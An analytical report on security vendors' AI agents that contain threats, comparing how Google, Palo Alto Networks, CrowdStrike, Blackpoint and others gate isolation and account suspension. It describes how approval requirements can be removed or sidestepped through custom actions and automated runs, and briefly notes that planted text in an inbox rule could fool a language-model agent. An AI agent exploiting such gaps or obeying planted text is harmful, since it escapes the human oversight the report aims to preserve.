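Villamil (2026), in *Autonomous red teaming debuts at CrowdStrike Fal.Con*, reports that Red Tempest probes a simulated copy of the customer's environment and Blue Solano fixes what Red Tempest finds, repeating the cycle until no route is left. According to eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike and NVIDIA Launch Dual-Use Cybersecurity AI*, the blue model develops and validates a defence, and the red model adapts and tries again. ChannelLife reports that the defensive side includes an agent for generating rules, and that NVIDIA tested the system in a simulation of its own network.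 This is mostly preparation for future attacks, as in the early demonstrations of Microsoft's green agents.

CrowdStrike writes that the harnesses "can autonomously act on risk" and that Blue Solano protects a business by deploying defensive measures, which could include containment. SC Media's *CrowdStrike launches AI models for cybersecurity with Nvidia* attributes "defensive containment measures" to Blue Solano. CrowdStrike's announcement does not use the word containment, and it does not name any containment action that the model may take in a customer's live systems or any approval step for such an action.

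CrowdStrike wrote in September that SafeMind "will operate" in Falcon and offered separate access to the models through a programme called Project QuiltWorks. eSecurity Planet reported that the company had not announced general availability or a price. Blue Solano may well acquire containment tools, but the launch documents do not show that it already isolates customers' machines.

CrowdStrike reported that its system had a 29 per cent higher detection rate than leading general-purpose models, remediated six times faster and cost 99 per cent less. Villamil (2026), in *AI control plane emerges as George Kurtz details SafeMind*, quotes different figures from Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, who said it was 52 per cent better at identifying vulnerabilities and 98 per cent cheaper. None of these figures measures how often the system would contain the wrong machine.

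In November 2026, CrowdStrike turned part of SafeMind into a product called Agentic Adversary Emulation. *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the product uses Red Tempest to find attack routes, generates patches, configuration changes or new detections to close them, then runs Red Tempest again to check the fix. It is in early access through QuiltWorks partners. Like SafeMind's loop, it addresses weaknesses before an attacker uses them.

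### Falcon Guardian

Falcon Guardian protects a business from the AI agents and coding assistants that its own staff use. It is easy to confuse with the products above because CrowdStrike also describes it in terms of agents and containment, but Guardian's purpose is to contain agents. In *Blast radius shrinks with CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian* (Villamil, 2026), the company's product chief, AJ Shipley, presents it as a way to limit the blast radius of such agents, meaning how much of the business they could disrupt if something went wrong.

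In November, CrowdStrike added an AI Kill Switch, which can halt a single compromised or straying agent or shut down all AI in the organisation. "A human makes that decision", Shipley told reporters. CrowdStrike (2026) says the switch gives quick control over access to AI models and is a foundation for coordinated containment of agents, so coordinated containment is still to come.

A company that lets an agent isolate its machines needs a reliable way to stop that agent, and Guardian may eventually help provide one. CrowdStrike has agreed to buy Fiddler AI, whose technology would record and explain each agent's actions. Alspach reports that CrowdStrike expects to complete the purchase by the end of January 2027.

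### CrowdStrike's own analysts and customers

Falcon Complete is the CrowdStrike service where an agent's verdict is most likely to start containment. CrowdStrike's own analysts run it, and they know the product well and already act on customers' machines. The company relaunched the service in March 2026 as "agentic MDR" (managed detection and response), and it is generally available.

According to CrowdStrike's data sheet *Falcon Complete*, the service's Fusion playbooks automatically isolate compromised computers and stop malicious programs when the threat is known. CrowdStrike calls this "deterministic automation" and explains in the launch post that predefined logic handles the same threat the same way every time. The agents speed up triage and investigation. Analysts decide where automation applies and keep authority over new or high-impact threats.

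CrowdStrike does not specify in either document whether a verdict from Charlotte AI can start one of the isolation playbooks. If a detection rule starts them, Falcon Complete is running a kind of automation that predates language models. If the agent's verdict starts them, CrowdStrike has let its own agent isolate customers' machines, which would be much stronger evidence for the practice than a feature list. A prospective customer could find out by asking to see the trigger of one isolation playbook.

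CrowdStrike reports that its service takes a median of one minute to contain a threat on an endpoint after detecting it. That figure combines automation, blocking by the Falcon software and work by analysts, so it doesn't show how much, if anything, the agents contribute.

Named customers praise Charlotte AI for things other than containing attacks. On CrowdStrike's product page, a security director at Mondelez credits it with helping analysts understand events quickly, and a director at Pegasystems values being able to test, trace and cap agents. A manager at American Express values how fast the team can build its own agents. This comes closest to delegated action, but the manager mentions only "select use cases" and does not describe an agent isolating a device or suspending an account. In a separate set of customer stories, CrowdStrike quotes a security engineer at Addition Financial who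 used Charlotte AI to write a query for an audit.

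## How Google and Palo Alto Networks join agents to playbooks

Google and Palo Alto Networks both connect language-model agents to playbooks, but Palo Alto Networks leaves more decisions to the model. In Google's design, the agent investigates an alert and reaches a verdict, and a playbook then carries out the response an engineer wrote for that verdict. Palo Alto Networks' agents can also plan the response and call the containment action themselves. This doesn't necessarily give them more authority, because by default they need a person's approval to isolate a machine, whereas in Google's published example a malicious verdict leads to isolation without an approval step.

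### From verdict to response in a Google playbook

Google's agent is called the Triage and Investigation agent. *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation* (WendyWillner, 2025) announced its public preview in November 2025. It was generally available by June 2026, when *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) described it as gathering evidence and giving verdicts with explanations. Like CrowdStrike's triage agent, it does not isolate machines or suspend accounts.

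A separate feature, agentic automation, lets a customer place this agent inside a playbook. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* is the guide to setting it up. In the stolen-password case, it could work as follows:

1. The alert about the foreign sign-in starts a playbook, which runs until it reaches the agent step and then waits.
2. The agent investigates and returns a verdict, a confidence level and some further findings in a form the playbook can read.
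3. A condition in the playbook checks the verdict and confidence against values an engineer chose, and selects a branch.
4. The playbook carries out the steps in that branch.

Google suggests three playbook branches. A true positive leads to a response such as "Isolate Host" or "Block User". A false positive with high confidence closes the alert, and a false positive with low or medium confidence goes to an analyst.

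In this example, the playbook checks the agent's confidence only when the agent labels the alert harmless. If the agent labels the finance employee's sign-in malicious with low confidence, the playbook blocks the employee as quickly as it would with high confidence. That may be reasonable for a trainee's laptop, which the team can reconnect in minutes, but not for the payroll server. The playbook can read the confidence level on any branch, so an engineer could add the same check for malicious verdicts.

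### Where Google's approval step goes

The agent step's "Action type" setting controls only whether the investigation starts automatically or manually, although it looks like an approval setting for containment. On manual, an analyst has to run the agent step from the case. The analyst does this before the agent reaches a verdict, so the playbook can still isolate a machine without anyone's approval.

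Google writes in the guide that agentic automation leaves customers "in charge of critical actions", and Ramsey and Chakravarty write that analysts keep "absolute control" of high-impact ones. The guide mentions a manual review step for when the agent reaches a harmless verdict but is unsure of it, but it does not describe an approval setting for the response steps. A customer could add the same kind of review step before "Isolate Host", as CrowdStrike's customers can in a Falcon Fusion workflow. A customer who copies Google's example without adding one gives the agent containment authority.

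The customer also chooses whether the playbook stops or continues without a verdict when the agent cannot process an alert. Continuing is risky if the engineer has written the next condition carelessly. For example, a playbook that closes the alert when the verdict is "false positive" and otherwise isolates the machine could isolate it just because the investigation failed. Requiring an explicit "true positive" before isolation avoids this.

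A partial failure is harder to notice. Google's retry setting applies when the agent itself fails to run, not when one of its tools fails. The agent might reach a verdict without the sign-in history it tried to fetch, and the playbook would treat that verdict like any other. An engineer can check for this by opening the agent's results for a few cases where a data source was down.

### What Google had released by August 2026

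Google's agentic automation entered public preview in the first quarter of 2026 (lkirkman, 2026, *Google SecOps Q1 2026 feature roundup*) and was still in preview on 9 June. Google Cloud's *Release notes* (2026) from then to 27 August announce previews of other agents but not general availability for agentic automation. A buyer should treat it as a preview unless Google confirms that its status has changed.

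Google's product page, *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations*, doesn't make clear whether agentic automation is in preview. It mentions no preview for agentic automation, but it also mentions none for two other agents that were in public preview in August.

| Agent or feature | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and Investigation agent | Investigates an alert and gives a verdict | Generally available by June 2026 |
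| Agentic automation | Lets a playbook act on the agent's verdict | Public preview from early 2026 |
| Threat Hunt Agent | Searches past data for missed attacks and opens a case | Public preview in August 2026 |
| Detection Engineering Agent | Drafts rules for detecting new attacks | Public preview in August 2026 |
| Third-Party Context agent | Fetches background from outside systems | Preview in April 2026 |

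Of these, only agentic automation connects a verdict to containment. The Third-Party Context agent, which SiliconANGLE (2026) listed among Google's April announcements, could still influence the verdict. Google's Jon Ramsey told SecurityBrief that this agent decides what information it needs about an account and fetches it from systems such as Workday. Previously, analysts looked it up themselves or used a prewritten script. A model may therefore choose the evidence on which a fixed playbook acts, even in Google's design.

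The Detection Engineering Agent affects containment earlier, because a playbook cannot respond to an attack that raises no alert. Google used this agent to check its own detection rules against a recent attack through the Axios software package. The rules caught the middle stages of the attack but missed the initial entry and the final outbound connection. Google then wrote new rules for those two stages.

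### Agents that plan the response

Palo Alto Networks launched Cortex AgentiX on 28 October 2025 as the successor to XSOAR, its software for running playbooks. At launch, Palo Alto Networks (2025) listed an endpoint agent that can contain computers and a network agent that handles "threat response, policy control and network management" across its own and other companies' firewalls. In the stolen-password case, the endpoint agent could isolate the server, and the network agent could perhaps block the foreign address. A mistake by the network agent might do more damage than one by the endpoint agent, because a bad firewall rule can cut off a whole office.

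As with CrowdStrike's products, the agents' names don't reliably indicate what the agents can do. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage Cortex AgentiX agents* attributes "real-time containment on endpoints and networks" to an agent named IT, which also handles patching and user accounts. A buyer who reviewed only the endpoint and network agents would miss the IT agent's power to contain attacks.

An analyst normally gives an agent a request in a chat window. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Manage agents*, the agent then writes a step-by-step plan, choosing from the actions assigned to it. An action can be a single command, such as isolating a computer, or can run a script, a prompt or a whole playbook. Cortex XSIAM, the company's main security operations platform, comes with more than 50 actions, and customers can add their own.

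Palo Alto Networks writes in *Key components and concepts* that agents are "bound by the same rules and robust permissions as a human user". This matches how agents work in the chat window. An analyst who is not allowed to isolate a computer cannot get an agent to do it, and an agent that an employee builds never has more permissions than that employee.

The claim is less accurate when software starts the work. Palo Alto Networks' *Create an automation rule* explains that the system performs any automated run, and that the permissions of the connected security tools limit what it can do. The limits on the user who triggered the case do not apply. For example, an analyst responsible only for the Paris office might be unable to isolate a London server through the chat window, but an automated run could still isolate it if the connected endpoint tool covers both offices. A review of an automated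 agent therefore needs to cover the permissions of those tools as well as the analysts' roles.

### The approval mark and who can remove it

Actions in AgentiX can be marked "sensitive", and an agent needs a person's approval to use one that is. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Manage actions*, ready-made actions are sensitive by default if they "affect system reality". It gives isolating a computer and revoking a user's access as examples of operations where approval is especially important. With these defaults, the agent can investigate the stolen password and prepare both actions, but it cannot carry out either without approval.

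In *Agentic Assistant security*, Palo Alto Networks writes that sensitive actions "never run automatically". This rule covers only actions marked as sensitive, and a user with the right permission can select "Mark as non-sensitive" in the list of actions, even for a ready-made action. If a user does this for the action that isolates computers, the agent can then isolate them without asking.

Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant role-based access control* does not specify which of two permissions, "Agents admin" or "Manage actions", lets someone change the approval mark on a ready-made action. The top administrators have full control. Below them, people with "Agents admin" can update all actions and switch the ready-made ones on and off, and people with "Manage actions" can create, update and delete actions. A customer can check whether "Manage actions" is enough by trying to change the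 mark from a test account that has only that permission.

Custom actions are another way around the default, because the customer decides whether each one needs approval. Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex Agentic Assistant Agents* recommends that security engineers have permission to build both actions and agents. An engineer could register a script that isolates computers, choose not to require approval for it, and give it to a new agent. The ready-made isolation action would still require approval, so an auditor who checked only that action would wrongly conclude that no agent could isolate a machine without approval. The audit should cover every action that can run an isolation command. Customers can also restrict which roles may run the underlying commands.

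The mark also applies to the action as a whole, and Palo Alto Networks does not describe a separate setting for each agent or machine. If a customer removes the mark so that one agent can isolate laptops at night, other agents with the same action may be able to isolate servers too. The customer would have to prevent this another way, such as by limiting which alerts start an agent or which machines the connected tool can isolate.

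Nikesh Arora, the company's chief executive, described this flexibility as an advantage. "You can decide when you want the agent to act," he said, as CRN Asia's *Palo Alto Networks unveils AgentiX automation platform* reports. Two AgentiX customers can therefore give the same agents very different authority, as two Charlotte AI customers can.

### Starting an agent without an analyst

An analyst who types "isolate this server" has approved the isolation, even if an agent sends the command. If the analyst types "deal with this incident" and the agent decides to isolate a server, nobody has approved that action unless the agent asks first. The approval mark therefore matters even in the chat window, and it matters more in Agentic Response, a feature that starts agents without anyone typing a request.

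With Agentic Response, the customer writes a rule for new alerts, which Palo Alto Networks calls issues. When an alert matches the rule, the system starts the chosen agent with a prewritten prompt. Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Response (Preview)* states that the agent works on its own except when an action is sensitive. It then pauses, adds a task to the case, and waits for a user to approve or decline the action.

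The company does not describe a deadline for answering a request for permission. With the default marks, an agent that began investigating the foreign sign-in at night could finish within minutes and then wait until morning for permission to revoke the employee's access. A customer who wants containment overnight must have somebody available to approve it or remove the mark.

A user needs the "Interact with agents" permission to answer a request in the agent's shared conversation. Palo Alto Networks recommends this permission for all its example roles, including the most junior analysts. It does not say whether the person approving an isolation must also have permission to isolate a computer directly. An organisation that wants only senior staff to approve isolations should test whether a junior account can approve one.

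Several details of the rules affect whether an agent starts at all:

- A rule runs only when an alert first arrives. If a minor alert becomes serious an hour later, the rule does not run again.
- Only the first matching rule runs. A rule near the top of the list that opens a ticket can prevent a later one from starting an agent.
- The system limits how many agents can run at once, so some may start late. An attack that raises hundreds of alerts could cause just such a delay.

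The customer can test a prompt on an existing alert before switching on the rule, but the test carries out real actions in other companies' products. Palo Alto Networks gives the example of a test that creates an actual ticket. If the prompt leads the agent to an unmarked isolation action, the test might isolate an actual machine. The company recommends editing the sample data, and a customer testing containment could enter the name of a spare computer.

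In *What’s New in Cortex (May ‘26)* (2026), Palo Alto Networks presented Agentic Response as already available to customers to "take response actions in real time". But its *Release Highlights* for the new version described the feature as a private preview available on request, and the company's undated guide also labels it a preview that is off by default. The May post is therefore weak evidence that many customers were letting agents start by themselves, and even weaker evidence that they had removed the approvals.

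The same release included Autonomous Playbooks, workflows that Palo Alto Networks writes and maintains. They analyse certain alerts and respond to the threats without waiting for an analyst. The company does not describe a language model choosing the response. The playbooks are on by default for customers whose systems Palo Alto Networks set up on or after 31 May 2026. A new customer could therefore see Cortex stop an attack automatically while Cortex's agents still needed approval for every isolation. As with Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, the customer would have to check which component acted before crediting an agent.

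### What the published figures count

Google's best-known figure is that its triage agent has investigated over 5 million alerts. Ramsey and Chakravarty gave this figure in June 2026, but SiliconANGLE had reported it on 22 April as the total for the past year. That year began months before the public preview, so the total probably includes earlier testing. The agent has handled a lot of work, but an alert counts towards the total whether the agent called it harmless, an analyst dealt with it, or a playbook isolated a machine.

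Google also says the agent cuts the time for a typical investigation from 30 minutes to 60 seconds. If approval then takes 40 minutes, containment comes 41 minutes after the investigation starts, compared with 70 minutes without the agent. That saving is useful, but proportionally much smaller than the cut in investigation time. Ramsey and Chakravarty's largest claim is a 70 per cent reduction in both breach risks and costs, but they don't explain how Google measured either.

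A count of AgentiX customers would be no more informative about containment. Even if more than 1,000 had enabled the product, some might use it only to look up threats or write scripts, and others might have kept every approval in place. The count would not distinguish customers whose agents had never isolated anything from those whose agents did so every night.

On the day it released AgentiX, Palo Alto Networks claimed that the product delivers "up to a 98% reduction in MTTR with 75% less manual work". That was too early for the figures to reflect long use by ordinary customers. "Up to" also describes the best case, so a typical customer may see a much smaller change. An unofficial copy of one of the company's promotional pages, *Innovate with Us*, attributes the same two percentages to the company's earlier security automation. If the copy is accurate, the figures predate the agents.

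The *Release Highlights* for the standalone version of AgentiX expand MTTR as mean time to resolve, while the promotional page expands it as mean time to response. Time to resolve runs until the case is closed. Because most alerts are harmless, an agent can shorten the average a great deal without containing a single attack. Suppose a team takes 30 minutes to resolve each of 100 alerts, of which 95 are false alarms. If an agent closes the false alarms in one minute each and the five real attacks still take 30, the average falls by about 92 per cent, to under two and a half minutes.

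Palo Alto Networks' customers could produce a better figure from their own records. The system's audit log records every agent action, the agent that ran it and the user who invoked it. A customer could count the isolations in a month that no person approved, then check how many of those its staff later reversed. No published figure from Google or Palo Alto Networks covers this.

### Choosing a branch or planning the action

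Google's agent affects containment by choosing a playbook branch that an engineer has already written, while Palo Alto Networks' agent can put together a new response.

| | Google's agentic automation | Palo Alto Networks' agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the model decides | The verdict and its confidence | Which actions to take, and in what order |
| What people decide in advance | The branches and the steps in each | Which actions an agent has, and which need approval |
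| Approval before isolating a machine | Only if the customer adds it | On by default for the ready-made action, but removable |
| What the customer can test | Every branch | The agent's plan for a sample alert |

Suppose the agent investigating the stolen password finds that the attacker has also installed a program on the server. A Google playbook that only blocks the user would leave the server connected, because the engineer did not include a step to isolate it. A Palo Alto Networks agent could add that step to its plan, but it could also wrongly add a step to isolate a second server, which the Google playbook could not do.

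The two companies broadly agree about this trade-off. Google Cloud writes that fixed automation can struggle with new situations, missing information and steps that fail. Palo Alto Networks recommends ordinary playbooks for complex workflows with predictable steps, and agents for shorter workflows that are harder to predict. The steps in containment are often predictable. There are only a few ways to cut off a stolen account, and an organisation can usually decide in advance which it prefers. An investigation is harder to script because each finding changes what to look for next. For most organisations starting out, this is a good reason to let the model investigate and leave the response to a playbook.

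A Google playbook is also easier to test thoroughly than a Palo Alto Networks prompt. With two verdicts and three levels of confidence, the playbook has to handle six combinations, plus the case where the agent returns nothing. An engineer can try all seven in an afternoon. These tests show what the playbook does when the agent is wrong, though not how often the agent is wrong. A test of a Palo Alto Networks prompt shows the agent's plan for one alert, and the agent may plan differently for the next.

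However, the limit is weaker if the agent also supplies the target, as with any playbook triggered by a verdict. Google's agent can return other findings along with its verdict, and later steps can use them. A playbook that takes an account name from those findings should check it against a list of protected accounts before blocking the account.

Palo Alto Networks also supports the pattern Google uses, so the choice of vendor does not settle the choice of design. Palo Alto Networks' *Feature Enhancements* describes AgentiX playbooks that contain a prompt to a language model and require the answer in a set format, so that later steps can read it. The format does not make the answer correct, and a wrong verdict of "malicious" will still start the response.

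Palo Alto Networks also suggests a design between the two for faults in cloud settings. The agent works out the cause, then chooses among playbooks that the customer has already approved. For the stolen password, one playbook might suspend the account and another might also isolate the server, with protected machines excluded from both. The agent could then respond to what it found on the server, but it could not take containment steps outside those playbooks. The customer would still have to decide whether the agent needs approval to start each playbook, because choosing the second one takes the server offline just as sending the isolation command directly would.

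## Startups and managed services that let agents act

Many smaller organisations have nobody watching for attacks at night. They pay a managed service provider (MSP) to look after their computers and accounts, and the MSP often buys its security monitoring from another company. The company doing the monitoring can set up an agent to contain attacks for all its clients at once, whereas a CrowdStrike or Google customer has to set one up itself.

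Blackpoint Cyber, a US company that sells monitoring through managed service providers (MSPs), has published the fullest account of letting an agent act. On 8 July 2026, it announced its AI SOC Agent as "the first generally available autonomous response capability" (Blackpoint Cyber, 2026). In a post the same day, *The Clock Is Ticking*, the company claims only that the agent is its own first such capability. The post is more accurate, because Microsoft's automatic attack disruption had been disabling accounts since 2023.

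### A suspension with no approval queue

Suppose the finance employee who typed a password into the fake login page works for a small firm whose MSP uses Blackpoint. The 2:10 a.m. sign-in would go through four steps:

1. A machine-learning filter separates likely threats from ordinary activity.
2. The agent compares the sign-in with known attack patterns. It looks for impossible travel (two sign-ins too far apart for one person to have made both), unusual hours and applications the employee doesn't normally use.
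3. The agent scores the threat against a confidence threshold that Blackpoint's analysts have set.
4. If the score meets the threshold, the agent suspends the account, forces a password reset, ends open sessions and logs its reasoning. Otherwise the case goes to an analyst, along with the agent's reasoning.

Blackpoint Cyber says in *Attackers Move in Seconds Defenses Often Take Hours* that high-confidence threats lead to immediate action with "no ticket, no approval queue", so the agent has containment authority. The company calls its approach "human-in-the-loop", but in *AI SOC That Acts in Seconds* the human step comes after containment, when the agent documents what it did and an analyst is available by phone.

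The agent acts only on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts, so it could lock the attacker out of the employee's email but could not isolate the server the attacker is copying files from. Blackpoint was still validating a version for endpoints, and its analysts handle other identity systems such as Cisco Duo, which checks logins.

The agent can use signals from both devices and accounts, which should help because a foreign sign-in alone is weak evidence. Exaforce (2026), which sells AI for security operations, makes the general point that an endpoint rule does not inherently account for what the same user is doing in a cloud application.

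A suspended account may also be re-enabled automatically. Some organisations keep a master list of accounts on their own servers and copy it to Microsoft's cloud, and the next copy could re-enable an account that was disabled only in the cloud. In a sample incident report, Blackpoint advises these clients to disable the account on their own servers too, but overnight there may be nobody at the firm to read that advice.

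### Whether a language model decides

Blackpoint says that its agent reasons, but does not say that a language model chooses which accounts to suspend. Its press release mentions large language models only as a technology that helps both attackers and defenders. Elsewhere the company refers to a "machine learning pre-filter" and a "proprietary model", and either term could describe software without a language model.

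Blackpoint's published description fits two different designs. In one, a conventional model scores the sign-in, and a high score triggers a fixed set of actions. A language model might write the explanation, but the user's account would be suspended without it. Much of the description fits this design, since the system produces a score, learns from analysts' past decisions and takes the same few actions each time.

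In the other design, the filter passes the case to a language model that gathers more evidence and reaches a verdict. Blackpoint's chief executive, Gagan Singh, seemed to describe something like this when he told the trade publication CRN that the AI would "investigate an incident, reason through it, reach a conclusion" (Fairfield, 2026, *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution*). Singh also said that it follows the company's standard procedures every time, which could be true of either design.

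The first design would resemble Microsoft's 2024 guided response without the analyst's approval. An attacker could still fool it by imitating the employee's normal behaviour, but probably not by writing a persuasive sentence in the name of an inbox rule, which might fool a language model that reads the rule.

On its own, Blackpoint's release is good evidence that a provider lets software suspend accounts without approval, but much weaker evidence that a language model decides which accounts to suspend. A buyer could ask Blackpoint whether the agent would suspend the same accounts with all its language models switched off. If it would, a language model does not make that decision.

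### Months of recommendations

Before release, Blackpoint tested its agent through shadow running, in which the agent recommended actions on live cases but did not take them. Fairfield reports that this lasted months. Analysts compared the agent's recommendations with their own judgment, asking, "Is this exactly what I would have done?" Blackpoint says it gave the agent authority to act only after its decisions consistently matched those of senior analysts for every type of threat it now handles alone.

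This is more preparation than many vendors describe, and it used the company's own live cases. But Blackpoint has not published how many cases it compared, how often the agent and the analysts agreed, or what rate it considered good enough. Singh's account also suggests that analysts saw the agent's conclusion before forming their own. Analysts who have just read a plausible explanation may agree with it more readily than those who investigate the case from scratch.

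The agent has also changed since those tests, because Blackpoint retrains it on analysts' decisions. The company says that validation continues but gives no results. Learning from analysts is also harder once the agent acts alone. During shadow running, an analyst checked each recommendation. Now the agent suspends the account immediately in high-confidence cases. It notifies the analysts, but Blackpoint does not say that they review every suspension. Some mistakes may be discovered only when a locked-out employee complains.

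Blackpoint gives inconsistent figures for the training data. The company refers to millions of protected accounts and thousands of breaches in its launch post, but to nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches in its press release from the same day. Even the smaller figures represent a lot of experience, but a buyer should ask which are right before relying on either set.

### What the 21 seconds cover

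Blackpoint reports that the agent contains a compromised account in under two minutes on average and in 21 seconds at best. The company illustrates the faster time with an invented user:

| Seconds after detection | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 | The agent's confidence meets the threshold |
| 11 | The agent suspends the account |
| 18 | The agent has ended the sessions and forced a password reset |
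| 21 | The agent notifies the human analysts |

In this example, the agent blocks new sign-ins after 11 seconds, but the attacker's existing session might last until the eighteenth second. These times are counted from detection, so they exclude any delay between the attacker's sign-in and the alert. If the sign-in record took five minutes to reach Blackpoint, the attacker would have had more than five minutes in the account.

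Blackpoint's analysts could also work quickly without the agent. In an undated case study, Blackpoint Cyber says they detected a foreign login at a client of DenaliTEK, an Alaskan IT provider, and disabled the account, stopping the compromise in three minutes. The company presumably chose a case that went well, so three minutes is not an average. Still, the case suggests the agent sometimes saves only a minute or two compared with an analyst who is ready to act.

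The saving should be larger when many alerts arrive together and have to wait for an analyst. Blackpoint's claim that AI cut "containment processing time" by 98 per cent may reflect this. If that figure and the two-minute average measured the same thing, containment would previously have taken up to 100 minutes on average. The comparison may not be valid, because the company labels the 98 per cent "early results" and does not explain what processing time includes.

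Buyers need to know how accurate Blackpoint's account suspensions are as well as how fast, but the company has not published the confidence threshold, the share of suspensions that were wrong or the number that staff reversed. Blackpoint Cyber's *Grow Your Business Fighthing the #1 Threat Vector* advertises "No false positives and alert fatigue". The better guide for buyers is the company's main product page, which explains how to restore an account after a false positive.

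A small error rate could affect many people. Blackpoint says it disrupted a compromised cloud account every 18 minutes on average in 2025, before the agent's general release, or about 29,000 accounts that year. If the agent took over all that work and 1% of its suspensions were wrong, it would lock out about 290 people a year by mistake. Stopping the other attacks might justify those mistakes, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the true number is about 290 or ten times higher or lower.

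Neither of the MSPs that Blackpoint quotes describes a suspension by the agent. Sean Furman of STF Consulting says the combination of AI and analysts gives his company confidence. William Kapes of Integritek praises the analysts for investigating and acting, and says competitors often left work to his team.

### Who consents, who exempts and who restores

When the agent locks out an employee, three organisations may be involved: Blackpoint, which runs the agent; the MSP, which resells the service; and the employee's firm. The firm bears most of the disruption but may have had the least say in giving the agent that authority.

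Clients consent mainly through contracts. Under Blackpoint Cyber's *Reseller Agreement*, the MSP must get each client to authorise Blackpoint to access its network. The MSP must also get the client either to accept Blackpoint's terms of service or to let the MSP accept them on its behalf. A client could therefore be subject to those terms without anyone there having read them.

Blackpoint Cyber's *Standard Services Agreement* has no clause on automated containment, but it allows the company to expand its services "in its sole discretion" at no additional cost. Blackpoint included the agent in every tier of its identity service at no additional charge, so the agreement appears to let the company add it without asking for a new signature. The launch material does not mention an opt-in.

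Some MSPs may have earlier agreed to let human analysts suspend accounts. The *Cloud Response Slick Sheet*, which describes the product DenaliTEK used, lists an option to let analysts disable a Google account. An MSP that turned this on should ask whether the setting now covers the agent too, and whether it can authorize the analysts and the agent separately.

Sophos' *Managed Detection and Response and Managed Detection and Response Plus*, the contract for a competing service, deals with authorisation more directly by defining a "Threat Response Mode", an authorisation model that the customer or its MSP selects. An MSP might still select the mode without consulting its client, but the client can ask which mode was selected.

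Blackpoint's analysts decide which actions its agent may take and under what conditions. The company's published information does not describe a way for an MSP or client to exempt particular accounts, such as the one that runs payroll. An MSP might be able to get exemptions by asking Blackpoint to write them into its order, because the terms of an individual order override the services agreement where the two conflict.

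The MSP's own administrator accounts need particular care. Blackpoint warns that attackers target MSPs because one compromised account can give access to dozens or even hundreds of clients. An agent that quickly suspends such an account could prevent a lot of damage, but a mistaken suspension could lock out the technicians whom all those clients rely on. An MSP should therefore keep an emergency account and find out whether the agent can suspend that too.

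Who restores access depends on whether the suspension was right. After a real attack, Blackpoint's sample incident report leaves the recipient to re-enable the account once it is secure and needed. After a false positive, Blackpoint says an analyst will re-enable the account immediately if someone contacts the company directly. The reseller agreement makes the MSP responsible for first-line support, so the employee would probably call the MSP, which would call Blackpoint. An attacker could make the same call while pretending to be the employee, so even an immediate restoration has to allow time to check the caller's identity.

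Even after the account is re-enabled, the employee must choose a new password and sign in again on every device, because the agent also forced a password reset and ended the employee's sessions. If the agent suspended the account at 2:15 a.m. and the employee noticed at eight, the firm might lose only part of a morning. It could lose much more if the employee was working through the night to meet a filing deadline.

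Blackpoint's contracts leave most of that loss with others. The services agreement generally excludes damages for business interruption and limits Blackpoint's total liability to the previous twelve months' fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence. The reseller agreement also requires MSPs to obtain terms that "fully release Blackpoint from any and all liability" to the client. A firm seeking compensation for a wrong suspension would need to check what its MSP has promised.

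A shared agent helps small clients because Blackpoint can use what it learns from an attack on one firm to protect the others, and a ten-person firm gets a fast response at night without employing security staff. But if a popular VPN service moved to new addresses and the agent mistook them for an attacker's, it could suspend employees' accounts at many firms within minutes. Blackpoint does not publish a limit on how many accounts the agent may suspend in an hour, so an MSP should ask whether one exists.

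In *The Next SOC Shift Is Here*, Linask thinks autonomous identity response will soon become a baseline expectation, and argues that MSPs and vendors will need to explain what the AI may act on and where people remain in control. An MSP would struggle to explain this for Blackpoint's agent from the published material alone, which omits the threshold and any exemptions.

### Expel's lists and Pondurance's smaller set of actions

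Expel, another managed security provider, gives clients more control over which accounts its software may disable. Its guide *Duo Cloud* covers the setup for Duo. The client first grants Expel permission to change user accounts. When Expel's SOC later identifies a compromised account, the software disables it and logs the user out.

The client can prepare a "Never disable" list or an "Always disable" list. With either list, the software disables only permitted accounts, and the rest become tasks for the client's own staff. If the client prepares no list, the software disables every account that Expel's SOC identifies, so a client that skips this step grants the broadest authority, probably without thinking of it as a decision.

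A "Never disable" list can also help an attacker. If an attacker takes over a listed account at night, such as the payroll administrator's, the account stays open until the client acts. The client should list only accounts for which somebody can answer a call at any hour.

According to Expel's guide, its SOC decides whether an account is compromised, but the guide doesn't specify whether a person or software makes that decision. If an analyst decides, no agent has containment authority. Expel is therefore a better example of a clearly defined set of permitted actions than of a language-model agent acting alone. The action can be reversed by setting the Duo account back to active, according to the guide.

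Pondurance makes a stronger claim about agents. BriefGlance's *Pondurance Launches Autonomous AI-Powered SOC to Slash Threat Containment Time* reports that its Kanati system operates autonomously in Microsoft 365, and that the company planned to offer it in a service called MDR Essentials by 30 April 2026. For a compromised account, the system can do three things:

- End the user's sessions.
- Revoke OAuth tokens, which let other applications use the account without its password. An attacker can use one to keep reading email after the password changes.
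- Make the user set up multi-factor authentication again. This is the second check, such as a code on a phone, that follows the password.

BriefGlance does not list suspending the account or resetting the password. The three actions it does list would usually disrupt an innocent employee less than Blackpoint's suspension, but they may be less reliable against an attacker who still knows the password. Depending on how the client has set up Microsoft 365, the attacker could sign in before the employee does and register their own phone for the second sign-in check. A buyer should ask whether Kanati resets the password before it asks for a new registration.

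Confidence again determines when the system acts. Pondurance's chief executive, Doug Howard, told CIO Influence, a trade site, that Kanati uses "contextual AI to achieve containment for high-confidence threats". He also said that security operations must avoid harming the customer's environment. Neither article gives the threshold or a count of wrong actions. BriefGlance reports a 90 per cent reduction in containment time but gives no starting point, so this could mean a reduction from ten hours to one or from ten minutes to one.

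### Critical Start leaves containment to analysts

Critical Start, also a managed security provider, uses agents heavily but keeps people in charge of containment. CIO Influence describes a process that runs from an alert to "analyst-led threat containment". The agents gather and examine the evidence, and each has a defined job and a record of its actions. The company says this has cut the time an analyst needs to investigate to 10 minutes.

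Sophos also says its analysts can block a user's sign-in, end current sessions and disable suspicious inbox rules in Microsoft 365, then restore access within seconds once the account is clean. Blackpoint's agent takes much the same actions. The main difference is that at Sophos an analyst decides to lock the account.

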